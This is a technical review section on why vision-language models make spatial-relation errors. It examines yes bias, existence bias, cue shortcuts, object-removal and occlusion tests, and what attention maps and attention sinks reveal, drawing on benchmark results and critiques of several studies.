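Sousa, de Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialChain*, come closer to a direct test by reporting accuracy separately for each correct answer. They took spatial questions about photographs from GQA, a dataset that lists the objects in each image and their relations. They favoured long questions that chain several relations and asked each model to reason before answering. The sensitivity and criterion values below are calculated from their percentages.

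| Model | Right when the answer is "yes" | Right when the answer is "no" | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7% | 59.3% | 1.06 | −0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.6% | 66.6% | 1.58 | −0.36 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 77.7% | 79.6% | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| GLM-4.1-9B | 80.4% | 83.0% | 1.81 | 0.05 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still lean towards "yes", with false-positive rates of 41% and 33%, but the two small open models don't. Claude and Qwen3-VL-4B are equally good at telling true from false here and differ almost entirely in their threshold for answering "yes". A yes bias is therefore not universal among recent models, and it doesn't disappear as models get bigger.

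Sousa and colleagues attribute the lean to language priors. Their data fit this explanation but can't rule out existence bias. Questions of the form "Is there X ...?" also combine two conditions, since the right answer may be "no" because the object is missing or in the wrong place. The correct answer is "yes" for 63% of the questions, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 63%, not 50%.

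### Frontier models on CueClash

*CueClash* (Dan, November 2026) tests stronger models on true/false statements about objects that are always in the scene. The images are rendered groups of four to eight coloured solids standing on a grey floor. The statements concern five relations: whether one object is closer to the camera than another, is taller than another, touches another, stands between two others, or would fit through the gap between two others.

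Each relation has a cue in the flat picture that usually gives the right answer. For fitting, the cue is whether the object spans fewer pixels than the gap. In one scene, a pink cube is 132 pixels wide and the gap behind it is only 60, so the cube looks too big. Measured on the floor, the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85, so it fits. Dan chose the statements so that half are true, and the cue is right for half of the true ones and half of the false ones. A model that always agrees therefore scores 50%, as does one that always follows the cue.

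The main results are for 600 statements of medium difficulty, with the models at low reasoning effort. The shortcut gap is the difference in accuracy between statements where the cue is right and statements where it is wrong.

| Model | Accuracy | Shortcut gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.7% | 21.3 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.5% | 35.0 points |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 81.7% | 24.7 points |

These figures limit the possible false-positive rate. Half of the statements are false, so GPT-5.5 would have accepted at most 43% of the false ones even if it never rejected a true one. The maximum is much lower where the cue is right. GPT-5.5 scored 96.0% on those statements, half of which are false, so it accepted at most 8% of the false ones. The objects were present in every case, so their presence is clearly not enough to make this model agree, although it could still make agreement more likely.

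The errors on fitting support the same conclusion. Half of the statements are negated ("would not fit"), so a model that always agreed would be right about half the time in each row of this table.

| Case | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits and looks it | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Doesn't fit and looks it | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Fits but looks too wide | 53% | 20% | 57% |
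| Doesn't fit but looks narrow enough | 83% | 47% | 43% |

GPT-5.5 is nearly perfect when the objects' sizes in the picture suggest the right answer, and scores below chance when they suggest the wrong one. A tendency to agree can't produce either result. The model does compare the objects, but it uses their sizes in the picture instead of their sizes in the scene.

When Dan replaced the picture with the objects' coordinates on the floor and an exact definition of each relation, all three models scored 99% to 100%, so they can apply the relations but have trouble getting the layout from the picture. More reasoning helps. At high effort, Opus 5.5's gap on fitting fell from 32 points to 10.

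The overall gaps probably overstate how much the models use cues. Many of the misleading "between" statements are borderline, and in every misleading "touching" case, a third object hides the point of contact. Without these two relations, the gaps across all difficulty levels range from 7 to 29 points.

### Height in the picture as a sign of distance

Another shortcut is to judge depth by height in the image, since things farther away on the ground usually appear higher up in a photograph of a street or a room. In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) sorted depth questions from two benchmarks by whether this rule gives the right answer. In EmbSpatial-Bench, the rule works for 81% of the questions and fails for 11%, with the rest too close to call. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 73.3% where the rule works and 41.7% where it fails. The gap was smaller on CV-Bench, where it scored 98.1%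 and 90.8%.

Photographs contain many other depth cues, so Min and colleagues also rendered a tunnel with objects on its floor, walls and ceiling. Moving an object around the tunnel changes its height in the picture but not its distance. Models answered yes/no questions (a typical one would be "Is the red ball closer to the camera than the blue cube?"), and each model's score was the average probability it gave to the correct answer. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 0.78 when the farther object was higher and 0.36 when it was lower.

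Existence bias doesn't predict such a gap. Both objects are visible in both kinds of scene, so a tendency to answer "yes" because they are present would affect the two scores equally, as long as "yes" is correct equally often in each. Something about the objects' positions must be changing the answer.

Whether this is a bias is less clear. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers to CV-Bench's depth questions followed the height rule 84.9% of the time, exactly as often as the rule was right. Height is a legitimate cue, and the model didn't overuse it overall, though it often followed the rule when the rule was wrong.

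The frontier models in CueClash show a milder version. They got 95% to 98% of CV-Bench's depth questions right but did 10 to 22 points worse on the 88 photographs where the lower object was farther away. But when Dan put objects on pedestals so that height was misleading, the same models got 16, 16 and 15 of 16 questions right. They may rely on height mainly when a photograph doesn't make clear what the objects are standing on.

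In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) found that several model families shifted their depth judgements towards misleading cues from height and apparent size, in both rendered scenes and photographs. Dan found no sign that the three frontier models used size to judge which object was closer, so models may be relying less on that shortcut.

### Errors without a "yes"

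Some relation errors occur in question formats that give the model no statement to agree with. Cui and colleagues found that two small recent models, InternVL3-2B and Qwen3-VL-4B, scored 98.1% and 99.0% on the left/right questions in What'sUp. In most of the errors across their tests, the model named the same relation whichever object was the subject. For example, if it said that the cup was left of the plate, it also said that the plate was left of the cup.

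This resembles answering "yes" to both versions of a question, but the presence of the objects can't explain why the model says "left" and not "right". The model may have ignored the objects' roles or put one of them in the wrong place. It may also have judged the subject's position in the whole picture instead of its position relative to the reference object.

Models make far more errors on more demanding scenes. *Do Vision–Language Models Understand 3D Scenes or Just Catalogue Objects?* (Maheshwari, Sahu and Verma, 2026) tested six models on 3,034 problems about generated indoor images, and trained annotators graded every answer. In some problems, the models had to say what would become visible if an object disappeared or turned transparent, or which objects to remove to reveal another. In others, they had to say what a reflection showed, or how to swap objects to reach a given order.

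| Task | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one object | 23.0% | 44.4% |
| Remove several objects | 24.2% | 44.2% |
| Make an object transparent | 24.1% | 43.5% |
| Identify reflections | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Reach an order with one swap | 92.5% | 96.5% |
| Reach an order with several swaps | 77.3% | 90.0% |

Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that the models lack a three-dimensional representation of the scene and work from something like a list of objects. A list of objects alone wouldn't be enough for the swaps, since a model needs the current order to change it. The low scores partly reflect strict grading. A model that named two of three hidden objects got no credit, so 23% here is not comparable to 23% on a yes/no test.

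Models also struggle with spatial questions about real photographs when the questions are multiple-choice and "yes" is not an option. In *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026), the best model, InternVL3.5-72B, answered 54.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 87.6% for people.

No published study seems to have tested a current frontier model for existence bias in a way that would settle the question. Such a test would use simple relations such as "above", have equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, and include scenes with one or both of the named objects missing. CueClash tests models that are no longer the newest, and it uses relations harder than "above". Still, GPT-5.5 reliably rejects false statements when appearances aren't misleading, so a false-positive rate near LLaVA's would be surprising.

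## Removing or covering objects

An occlusion test checks whether a model's answer changes when part of a picture is covered or removed. Suppose LLaVA-1.5 answers "yes" to "Is the pink circle above the green star?" because both shapes are present. Removing the circle should then change the answer to "no". If the model instead answers "yes" regardless of the picture, removing the circle should make no difference.

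A switch to "no" when the circle is removed is only weak evidence of existence bias, because the statement is then false and a model that understood relations perfectly would also answer "no". Answers that stay at "yes" are more informative, because they show which objects the model doesn't need in order to answer "yes".

### Blank pictures

Karthikeyan and colleagues asked LLaVA yes/no relation questions about plain black and plain white pictures, and it mostly answered "no". When the pictures contained shapes, it accepted about 96.5% of the false statements. The questions were of the same kind in both cases, so something in the picture must contribute to the false positives. Neither the language prior nor a fixed habit of answering "yes" can explain them alone.

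Blanking a photograph removes everything, including the room and the lighting, but these scenes had plain backgrounds, so blanking them removed only the shapes. The test can't show which shapes matter, because both readings of existence bias predict "no" for an empty picture. It also doesn't rule out that the language prior influences answers when shapes are present.

An empty picture may also push a model towards "no" regardless of the question. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this with POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a photograph. When they replaced the photographs with black pictures, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "no" to all 300 questions, but Gemma-3-12B answered "yes" to 36% of them.

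In *VoCoT*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) had already used black pictures to test for language priors. They trained a model called VolCano to state the coordinates of each object while reasoning about a question, then replaced the photographs in VSR with black pictures and asked about the original statements. VolCano answered "no" 99% of the time, but a variant that reasoned in words alone answered "yes" to 26% of the statements. Of those "yes" answers, 54.1% matched the original photographs. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the variant was relying on typical arrangements, such as televisions on tables.

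The evidence for that is weak. If they used all 1,222 statements in their VSR test set, the variant answered "yes" about 318 times, so 54.1% is only about one and a half standard errors above 50%. The difference between 1% and 26% is much clearer, and it shows that training can change how readily a model answers "yes" with nothing to look at.

### Removing one named object

Karthikeyan and colleagues next took false statements that LLaVA had accepted, removed either the subject or the reference object from the picture, and repeated the question. The table shows how often LLaVA still answered "yes".

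| Level | Shapes left | Subject removed | Reference object removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 41.3% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 46.3% | 38.1% | 42.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 56.8% | 44.3% | 50.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 79.8% |
| 4 | 3 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% |

The paper concludes that removing the named objects reduces false positives "only when no other objects remain", but its results for scenes at levels 0 to 2 contradict this. Those scenes contain two shapes, so one remains after the removal, yet about half or more of the "yes" answers disappeared. Only the blank pictures had no shapes left. The results support the weaker claim that "yes" answers are more likely to persist when more shapes remain.

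At level 4, LLaVA nearly always accepted a statement about an object that was no longer there. This shouldn't happen if it answers "yes" only when both named objects are present. The result fits the other reading of existence bias much better, in which the presence of any objects is enough for a "yes".

The table compares original and edited scenes with the same number of shapes. The middle column gives the false-positive rates for the original scenes, and the last column gives the rates after an object was removed.

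| Shapes in the picture | "Yes" with both named objects present | "Yes" with one named object missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 41–51% |
| 2 | 90–91% | 80% |
| 3 | 96% | 95% |
| 4 | 99% | – |

Whether the picture contains the shapes named in the question matters somewhat when it has two shapes, but hardly matters when it has three. A strict rule requiring the named objects would make every figure in the last column 0%, and one accepting any object would make them all 100%. The figures look more like a score for "yes" that rises with each extra shape, plus a smaller increase when the shapes are the right ones.

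The percentages exaggerate how much the effect of removal shrinks in crowded scenes. The yes rate fell from 100% by 59 points at level 0 and by only 5 at level 4, but LLaVA was already closer to always answering "yes" at level 4, where even a large change in the evidence changes few answers. On the standard-deviation scale of signal detection theory, the shift is about 1.6 at level 0 and about 0.8 at level 4, so removing a named object had roughly half as large an effect in the crowded scenes.

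### Other explanations for the surviving "yes"

LLaVA may not have detected that the object was missing. If it mistook one of the remaining shapes for the circle, its answer could still have depended on detecting both named objects.

Its answers to existence questions give a rough limit on this. At level 4 it answered 69.4% of them correctly. If half of the questions were about missing objects, it wrongly reported a missing object as present at most 61% of the time, well short of 95%. Mistaken identity is therefore unlikely to explain everything at level 4, although the existence questions used a different prompt and perhaps a different threshold for "yes". At level 0 the same limit is 40%, so failing to notice the removal could account for almost all of the 41% of answers that stayed at "yes".

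Asking LLaVA "Is there a pink circle?" about the edited picture would check this directly. If it answered "no", but "yes" to "Is the pink circle above the green star?", it would be affirming a relation involving an object it had reported absent.

The answers are also ambiguous. The question "Is the circle above the star?" assumes there is a circle. A person would point out that there isn't one, but the prompt allowed only "yes" or "no". A "no" could mean that the relation doesn't hold, that the circle is missing, or that the picture doesn't fit the question. So the loss of "yes" answers at the lower levels doesn't show that LLaVA had treated the circle's presence as evidence for "above".

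Offering a third answer besides "yes" and "no" might not help. When Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as an option on POPE, LLaVA never chose it, even for an entirely black picture.

Selecting only false positives also biases the result, because the yes rate starts at 100% and any disturbance to the picture can only lower it, whether or not the removed object mattered. The bias should be small here, since LLaVA had accepted at least 90% of the false statements at every level.

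The published rates may include true statements as well as false positives. The accuracy figures for level 0 fit a set of 160 questions, of which 80 were false, and LLaVA accepted 72 of the false ones. No whole number out of 72 gives the reported 41.25%, but 66 out of 160 does. At level 2, the reported 56.76% and 44.26% match 168 and 131 out of 296, which also fits the total number of questions at that level. If the rates do include true statements, the starting points would be about 91% at levels 0 and 1, 95% at level 2, 98% at level 3 and 99% at level 4. Removal would still have had much less effect in the crowded scenes.

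The most important gap is that nobody removed an object that the question doesn't mention. A level 4 picture has two such shapes. Removing one would leave three shapes, just as removing the circle does, but the circle and the star would both still be there. If the yes rate dropped equally in both cases, the drop would depend on how many shapes were left, regardless of which ones they were. Pictures with two shapes contain only the circle and the star, but replacing the circle with, say, a blue square would keep the number at two.

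### Covering objects in photographs

Lan and colleagues first deleted three-quarters of the visual tokens at random, and the POPE accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B fell by only about three percentage points. To find out what the models were relying on, they then edited the photographs.

They worked with POPE questions whose correct answer was "yes". One program found the object in the photograph and another traced its outline. They then made three kinds of edit:

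- **Mask:** they painted the object's own pixels black.
- **Box:** they painted the whole rectangle around the object black.
- **Swap:** an image generator, Gemini 3, replaced the object with an unrelated one.

The swaps needed manual checking, and 117 pictures passed. The researchers also applied the mask and the box to MME and to A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require general knowledge. Each group of three numbers in the table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for the original picture, the mask and the box, in that order.

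| Model | POPE | POPE after a swap | A-OKVQA | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 / 87 / 71 | 63 | 77 / 68 / 65 | 74 / 48 / 20 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 / 75 / 44 | 27 | 86 / 73 / 69 | 80 / 60 / 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 / 94 / 84 | 34 | 89 / 73 / 68 | 85 / 65 / 41 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 / 90 / 74 | 35 | 90 / 80 / 74 | 83 / 59 / 28 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 / 80 / 57 | 37 | 88 / 77 / 71 | 83 / 64 / 40 |
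| Gemma-3-12B | 96 / 83 / 59 | 50 | 84 / 74 / 67 | 79 / 59 / 45 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 94 / 67 / 46 | – | 82 / 66 / 60 | 82 / 54 / 27 |

Every model answered "yes" less often after each edit, so they all used visual information about the object. But on POPE, every model kept most of its "yes" answers when the object was masked, and five of the seven kept more than half when a box covered it. The yes rate depended on the benchmark as well as the model. With a box over the object, LLaVA had one of the higher yes rates on POPE but the lowest on MME.

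A mask that blackens only the pixels of a giraffe leaves a black patch in the shape of a giraffe, so the outline is still visible. A box covers the outline too, which is probably one reason it has a larger effect. But the box also hides whatever is next to the object, so the difference between the two effects reflects both the loss of the outline and the loss of nearby clues.

Some of the "yes" answers after covering are also reasonable, because covering an object doesn't show that it is absent. If a black rectangle covers a fielder's hand in a picture of a baseball game, there is probably a glove behind it.

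A swap rules out that explanation, because a different object is visibly in the original object's place. Qwen3-VL-8B's yes rate was 84% with the box but only 34% after the swap. LLaVA's rate differed little, at 71% with the box and 63% after the swap. The swap figures may cover a slightly different set of pictures.

The extra "yes" answers after a swap probably come from the rest of the scene. For example, a tennis court still suggests a racket when the racket has been replaced with a teapot. A general tendency to answer "yes" can't explain LLaVA's 63%, because on unedited POPE photographs the model wrongly reported an absent object only 4% of the time. Qwen3-VL-8B did so 1% of the time. Both figures come from the version of the test that included "unknown" as a third answer, an option neither model chose.

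Lan and colleagues compared blacking out three-quarters of each picture with placing a box over the object alone. In three of the seven models, the larger blackout reduced reports of the object more. LLaVA still reported 61% of the objects after the larger blackout and 71% with the box. The figures were 58% and 84% for Qwen3-VL-8B, and 67% and 74% for Qwen3-VL-32B. The other four models showed the opposite pattern, most clearly Gemma, with 82% after the larger blackout and 59% with the box. The larger blackout must often have hidden the object as well, so this isn't a clean comparison of object and context.

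### What the score for "yes" shows

A model can still answer "yes" after its preference for that answer has weakened considerably, so Lan and colleagues also measured the log-odds, the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no". They report these figures for 149 POPE questions but do not name the model.

| Picture | Mean log-odds | Median log-odds | Mean probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
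| Original | 4.56 | 5.12 | 0.93 |
| Mask | 2.20 | 2.44 | 0.77 |
| Box | 1.14 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Swap | 1.05 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Entirely black | −0.14 | 0.00 | 0.47 |

For the median picture, "yes" was about 167 times as likely as "no" before masking and only 11 times as likely afterward. Despite this large drop, the answer was still "yes", so a test that counts answers would record no change.

The entirely black picture is a natural zero point. Relative to it, the mask removed about half of the average support for "yes", while the box and the swap each removed about three-quarters. The quarter that remained after the box or the swap must come from elsewhere in the picture. In 14% of cases, masking the object didn't reduce the support at all.

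None of this tests existence bias itself, since POPE's questions are about whether an object is present, not how it relates to another. It does expose a weakness in removal tests on photographs. If a model can still infer a removed cup from the saucer and the breakfast table, its "yes" to "Is the cup on the table?" could come from that inference. The coloured shapes avoid this problem because nothing about a green star suggests a pink circle nearby.

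### Missing parts in newer models

Models released in 2026 still commonly use context to fill in what is missing. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) made 452 edits to real photographs, each removing one essential part of an object, such as the handlebar of a bicycle or the spout of a kettle. They asked nine models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

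The models correctly answered "not visible" for 40% to 70% of the edited pictures. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best with 70.1%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 54.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol 46.9%. People answered correctly 98% of the time. On the unedited photographs, used as a control, the models were correct 94% to 100% of the time, so they could recognize the named parts when those were visible.

These errors don't seem to come only from a tendency to agree with the question, because they persisted when the prompt didn't mention the missing part. Luo and colleagues asked five of the models to list every part they could see, and the models listed the removed part in 20% to 49% of the pictures. After a correction for visible parts that the models leave out, the detection rates were 40% to 67%, close to those for the direct question.

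A missing handlebar is an extreme case because bicycles almost always have one. In an ordinary scene, the presence of one object is a less reliable sign of another, so the inference that a missing object is present should be weaker.

### Choosing a way to remove an object

Each method of removal leaves some evidence of the object behind or adds something new to the picture.

| Method | What it removes | What it leaves | What it adds |
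|---|---|---|---|
| Blank picture | Everything | Only the question | An unusual input, which may have its own typical answer |
| Mask | The object's colour and texture | Its outline and the whole scene | A black patch |
| Box | The object, its outline and nearby details | The rest of the scene | A black rectangle that may be hiding something |
| Inpainting | The object and its outline | The scene, sometimes with shadows or fragments | Invented background and traces of editing |
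| Swap | The object | The scene and the number of objects | A new object and traces of editing |
| Redrawing a synthetic scene | The object | The other shapes | Nothing, on a plain background |

Inpainting fills the gap with a plausible continuation of the background. (Researchers can also replace the object's visual tokens inside the model and leave the picture alone.)

Black patches can themselves affect a model's output. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that masking a small part of a picture, no matter which part, made convolutional networks choose the wrong class. The networks seemed to be responding to the pattern of the mask and not to what was still visible. LLaVA's image encoder is a transformer, a different kind of network, so the effect may not be the same size. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that filling pixels with a fixed value doesn't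 necessarily remove information, and recommends inpainting or blurring instead.

Inpainted images also need checking. *BEAF* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2024) used inpainting to make 1,727 edited versions of 500 photographs. The automatic edits often left shadows or fragments, and a leftover tail is enough to suggest that a cat is present. Human annotators sorted the results and repaired the bad ones. *Behind the Magic, MERLIM* (2023) describes an automatic check in which one object detector confirms that the object is gone and another looks for unintended changes elsewhere.

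An edit that looks clean to people can still show up in a model's hidden states. Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell edited pictures from originals using the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B. From the second layer onwards, it ranked an edited picture above an original about 90% of the time. The probe may have been detecting traces of the editing software rather than the missing part. When they trained probes on the visual tokens instead, a region far from the removed part worked just as well as the region where the part had been. Such traces could also explain why a model's answer changes after an edit.

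*BEAF* includes a control for such side effects. After removing an object, Moon and colleagues also asked about objects they hadn't touched, and counted how often those answers changed between right and wrong, a measure they call "Indecision". If removing an apple also changes the answer about a chair, the edit has affected more than the apple. The object-removal test on LLaVA has no such control.

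In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu and colleagues used inpainting to remove one object from each What'sUp photograph. Because a model can infer a missing object from context, they kept only the pairs of original and edited photographs in which the model recognised the object before the edit and no longer reported it afterwards. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same precaution for COCO photographs. Applied to the coloured shapes, this filter would leave only pictures in which LLaVA no longer reports the missing circle. If LLaVA still answered "yes" to 95% of the relation questions about those pictures, mistaking something else for the circle would no longer be a plausible explanation.

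## What attention maps show

Attention maps provide evidence without requiring changes to the picture. Karthikeyan and colleagues extracted maps from every layer and head of LLaVA-1.5-7B for three parts of each yes/no relation question: the subject ("pink circle"), the relation ("above") and the reference object ("green star"). When a phrase had several tokens, they averaged the tokens' maps.

### Four measures

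Take one word, one layer and one head, and let $a_i$ be the attention weight on patch $i$. The share of attention on the image is the sum over all 576 patches:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{576} a_i$$

The remaining $1 - s$ falls on text.

Entropy describes how widely the attention spreads over the image. Dividing each weight by the share gives $p_i = a_i / s$, and then

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{576} p_i \ln p_i$$

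Attention spread evenly over all 576 patches has an entropy of 6.36, compared with 2.77 when it is spread evenly over 16 patches. The second figure is the same wherever those 16 patches are, so entropy can't show whether the attention is on the right object.

The centre of mass is the average position of the attention, with the row and column of each patch, $x_i$, weighted by $p_i$. The object's centre is the plain average over the set $G$ of patches that it covers. The distance between the two is

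$$d = \left\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{576} p_i x_i - \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{i \in G} x_i \right\rVert$$

An attention map's centre of mass can lie in a place that gets no attention. If half of the attention falls on a circle in row 4 and half on a star in row 20, the centre is in row 12, on empty background.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures overlap. The researchers took the patches with the largest weights until these made up a chosen percentage of the attention, and compared this attended set $A$ with the object's patches:

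$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap G|}{|A \cup G|}$$

Suppose an object covers 16 patches and the attended set has 32, of which 12 are on the object. Together they cover 16 + 32 − 12 = 36 patches, so the IoU is 12/36, or 0.33. For comparison, 32 patches picked at random would score only about 0.02. The object's size also limits the score. With 32 attended patches, an object that fills a single patch, as at levels 0 and 1, can't score above 1/32, or 0.03, even if the attention covers it completely.

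### Attention to the named objects

LLaVA puts most of its attention on text, although the image supplies about ten times as many tokens. For the relation word, the image's share of attention is highest in the first two layers, then rises again in layers 10 to 15 and in the last layer. Entropy starts high and falls in the middle layers, where attention becomes more concentrated.

The maps also differ from word to word. At "pink circle", the attention of many heads is centred closer to the circle than to the star, and at "green star" the pattern reverses. This effect is strongest in layers 11 to 15. At the relation word, Karthikeyan and colleagues found only a weak shift, with the attention of some heads moving from the subject towards the reference object in later layers.

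The paper's main text describes this localisation as reliable, but its appendix notes that IoU "remains low overall" and increases only weakly in a small set of heads. Both descriptions can fit the same maps. If the attended set is a 12-by-12 block centred on a 4-by-4 object, the distance is zero but the IoU is 16/144, or 0.11. The results support the claim that attention moves towards the named object, but not that it picks out the object's patches precisely.

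Attention on the right objects is equally consistent with existence bias and relational reasoning. A model has to find the circle and the star whether it is checking that both are present or judging whether the circle is above the star, though the second task also requires comparing their positions. An attention map can show that the model takes information from the star's patches, but not whether that information is about the star's colour, presence or position.

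Word order also limits what attention maps can show. A token's attention depends only on the text up to that point, so the attention at "pink circle" is identical for "Is the pink circle above the green star?" and "Is the pink circle below the green star?" It therefore can't reveal how the model handles the relation. Only the name of the reference object and the tokens after it can combine information about both objects and the relation.

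The maps are relevant to the version of existence bias in which any objects count. Attention shifts with the word, so LLaVA must distinguish the named shape from the others to some extent. Yet in pictures with four shapes, removing a named shape lowered the yes rate by only about five percentage points. The model seems to have information about which shape the question names, but its answer hardly depends on that information.

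### False positives and the wrong side

Karthikeyan and colleagues also recorded the direction from the reference object to the attention's centre of mass. In some heads, this direction predicted whether the answer was correct. They measured how well it did so with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance).

False positives often occurred when the model attended to the subject but the subject was on the wrong side of the reference object. For example, LLaVA might attend to a circle below the star and still answer "yes" to "Is the circle above the star?" Karthikeyan and colleagues infer that the circle's presence was enough to trigger the "yes".

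When a statement is false, the subject is always on the wrong side, so any model that attends to the subject will attend to the wrong side, including one that correctly answers "no."

The AUROC has a similar problem. LLaVA answered "yes" to about 99% of true statements and 96.5% of false ones, so about 97% of its correct answers were to true statements and about 99% of its errors were to false ones. The direction of attention could therefore predict correctness just by tracking where the subject was.

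Comparing the false statements LLaVA accepted with those it rejected would be more useful. If attention fell on the subject equally often in both groups, attention to the subject wouldn't explain the false positives. But LLaVA rejected few false statements, especially in crowded scenes.

### Attention sinks

Some patches attract attention regardless of the question. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, call them visual attention sinks. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same few patches, mostly in the background, get large attention weights whether the current word is "knife" or "cup". The hidden states of these patches have extreme values in two of their 4,096 dimensions. The token that opens every sequence, a well-known sink in language models, has extreme values in the same two dimensions. A head's attention weights must add up to one even when nothing relevant is present, and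 sinks may receive the leftover weight.

A large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect, because the weight multiplies a transformed version of the patch's hidden state. Kang and colleagues measure what patch $j$ contributes to token $i$ as

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV} \rVert$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $x_j$ is the patch's hidden state and $W_{OV}$ is a matrix that the head learned in training. Sinks have large weights but contribute little. When the researchers stopped text tokens from drawing on the sinks, performance barely changed. Blocking the same number of random visual tokens reduced it considerably.

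Newer models have sinks too. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found them in seven of ten models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four patches per image held 66% of the attention on the image in the layer where sinks were strongest. The strength of the sinks seems to depend more on the language model than on the image encoder. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share an encoder but have different language models, and their sinks held 2% and 24% of the attention on the image, respectively.

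Zhang and colleagues removed the sinks by editing the vectors that attract attention to them. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the most-attended patch had never been on the object in question, but after the edit it was on that object in 47% of images. Accuracy stayed at 73%, and 99% of the answers were unchanged. Most of the freed attention went to the language model's own text sink. When they forced that attention onto the image instead, attention to the object rose by a factor of up to 2.6, but accuracy still didn't change.

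Zhang and colleagues found that the sinks in the Gemma 4 models do pass on information. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) reports that sinks in the image encoder carry coarse information about the scene. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that the language model largely disregards the encoder's sinks and develops its own, which makes the two separate phenomena.

Sinks distort all four measures. Suppose 75% of the attention on the image is on an object centred at row 16, column 16, and 25% on a sink at row 0, column 0. The centre of mass is then at row 12, column 12, more than five patches from the object. Karthikeyan and colleagues noticed that many heads attended to sinks or irrelevant shapes, but their measures include every patch.

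However, wasted attention doesn't seem to be the main cause of spatial errors. Kang and colleagues moved attention from sinks to other patches in selected heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model's score on the two-dimensional part of CV-Bench, which covers counting and spatial relations, rose only from 56.8% to 57.6%.

### Attention as a predictor of correct answers

If attention mattered for relational errors, attention maps for correct and wrong answers should differ. In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether concentrated attention is associated with correct answers in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Their 3,090 samples were 1,000 POPE questions, 1,000 counting questions, 1,000 spatial-relation questions and 90 open-ended questions. For each map, they calculated the entropy and counted the separate clusters of most-attended patches.

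Correctness had a correlation of 0.001 with the number of clusters and −0.012 with entropy. Both 95% confidence intervals lie between −0.05 and 0.04, so any linear relationship in the pooled data is probably weak.

These measures describe the shape of the attention but not its location. A map focused on the wrong object has a single cluster, just like a map focused on the right one. The ideal shape also depends on the question. One cluster might be best for "Is there a dog?", while a question about a circle and a star should probably produce two. Pooling different kinds of questions can hide relationships that hold within each kind.

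Mann and colleagues also trained a classifier on LLaVA's attention maps from all 32 layers. They averaged the maps over heads, which preserves the location of the attention. The classifier predicted whether LLaVA's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.725, well above chance but slightly below the 0.784 they got by sampling ten answers and checking how often the answers agreed.

Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma, so the answers depended on those patches. Lan and colleagues deleted far more of the picture at random, but LLaVA's accuracy fell much less. The two tests used different questions, but the contrast suggests that highly attended patches matter more than the average patch.

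In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured where models attend, using questions for which people had marked the part of the image containing the answer, such as a line on a receipt. In the deeper layers, the marked patches got much more attention than the others even when the model's answer was wrong, so attending to the right evidence does not guarantee a correct answer.

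Liu and colleagues then used the maps to highlight the evidence in each picture. They chose the layers whose attention best matched the marked regions in a small sample, darkened the parts that got little attention in those layers, and asked the model the question again. Across eight models, the share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 5.67 points.

LLaVA-NeXT-7B gained the most, rising from 38.5% to 49.6%. But the researchers had trouble extracting its attention and used maps from Qwen2.5-VL instead, so its gain doesn't show that the model had already found the evidence. The Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 models, which used their own maps, gained 4.6 to 6.5 points.

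All of these questions were about text in photographs and documents, where much of the difficulty is finding the right line. No single patch contains the answer to "Is the circle above the star?", so a model would still have to compare the two objects' positions even if both were highlighted.

### Adjusting attention on relation questions

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?*, argue that misplaced attention contributes to relation errors. They showed LLaVA-1.5 photographs from What'sUp and asked four-option questions such as "Where is the beer bottle in relation to the armchair?" They then used an object detector to mark both objects and measured how closely the final token's attention matched the marked areas. On the furniture photographs, this overlap predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.948 at layer 17, compared with 0.520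 at the first layer and 0.766 at the last.

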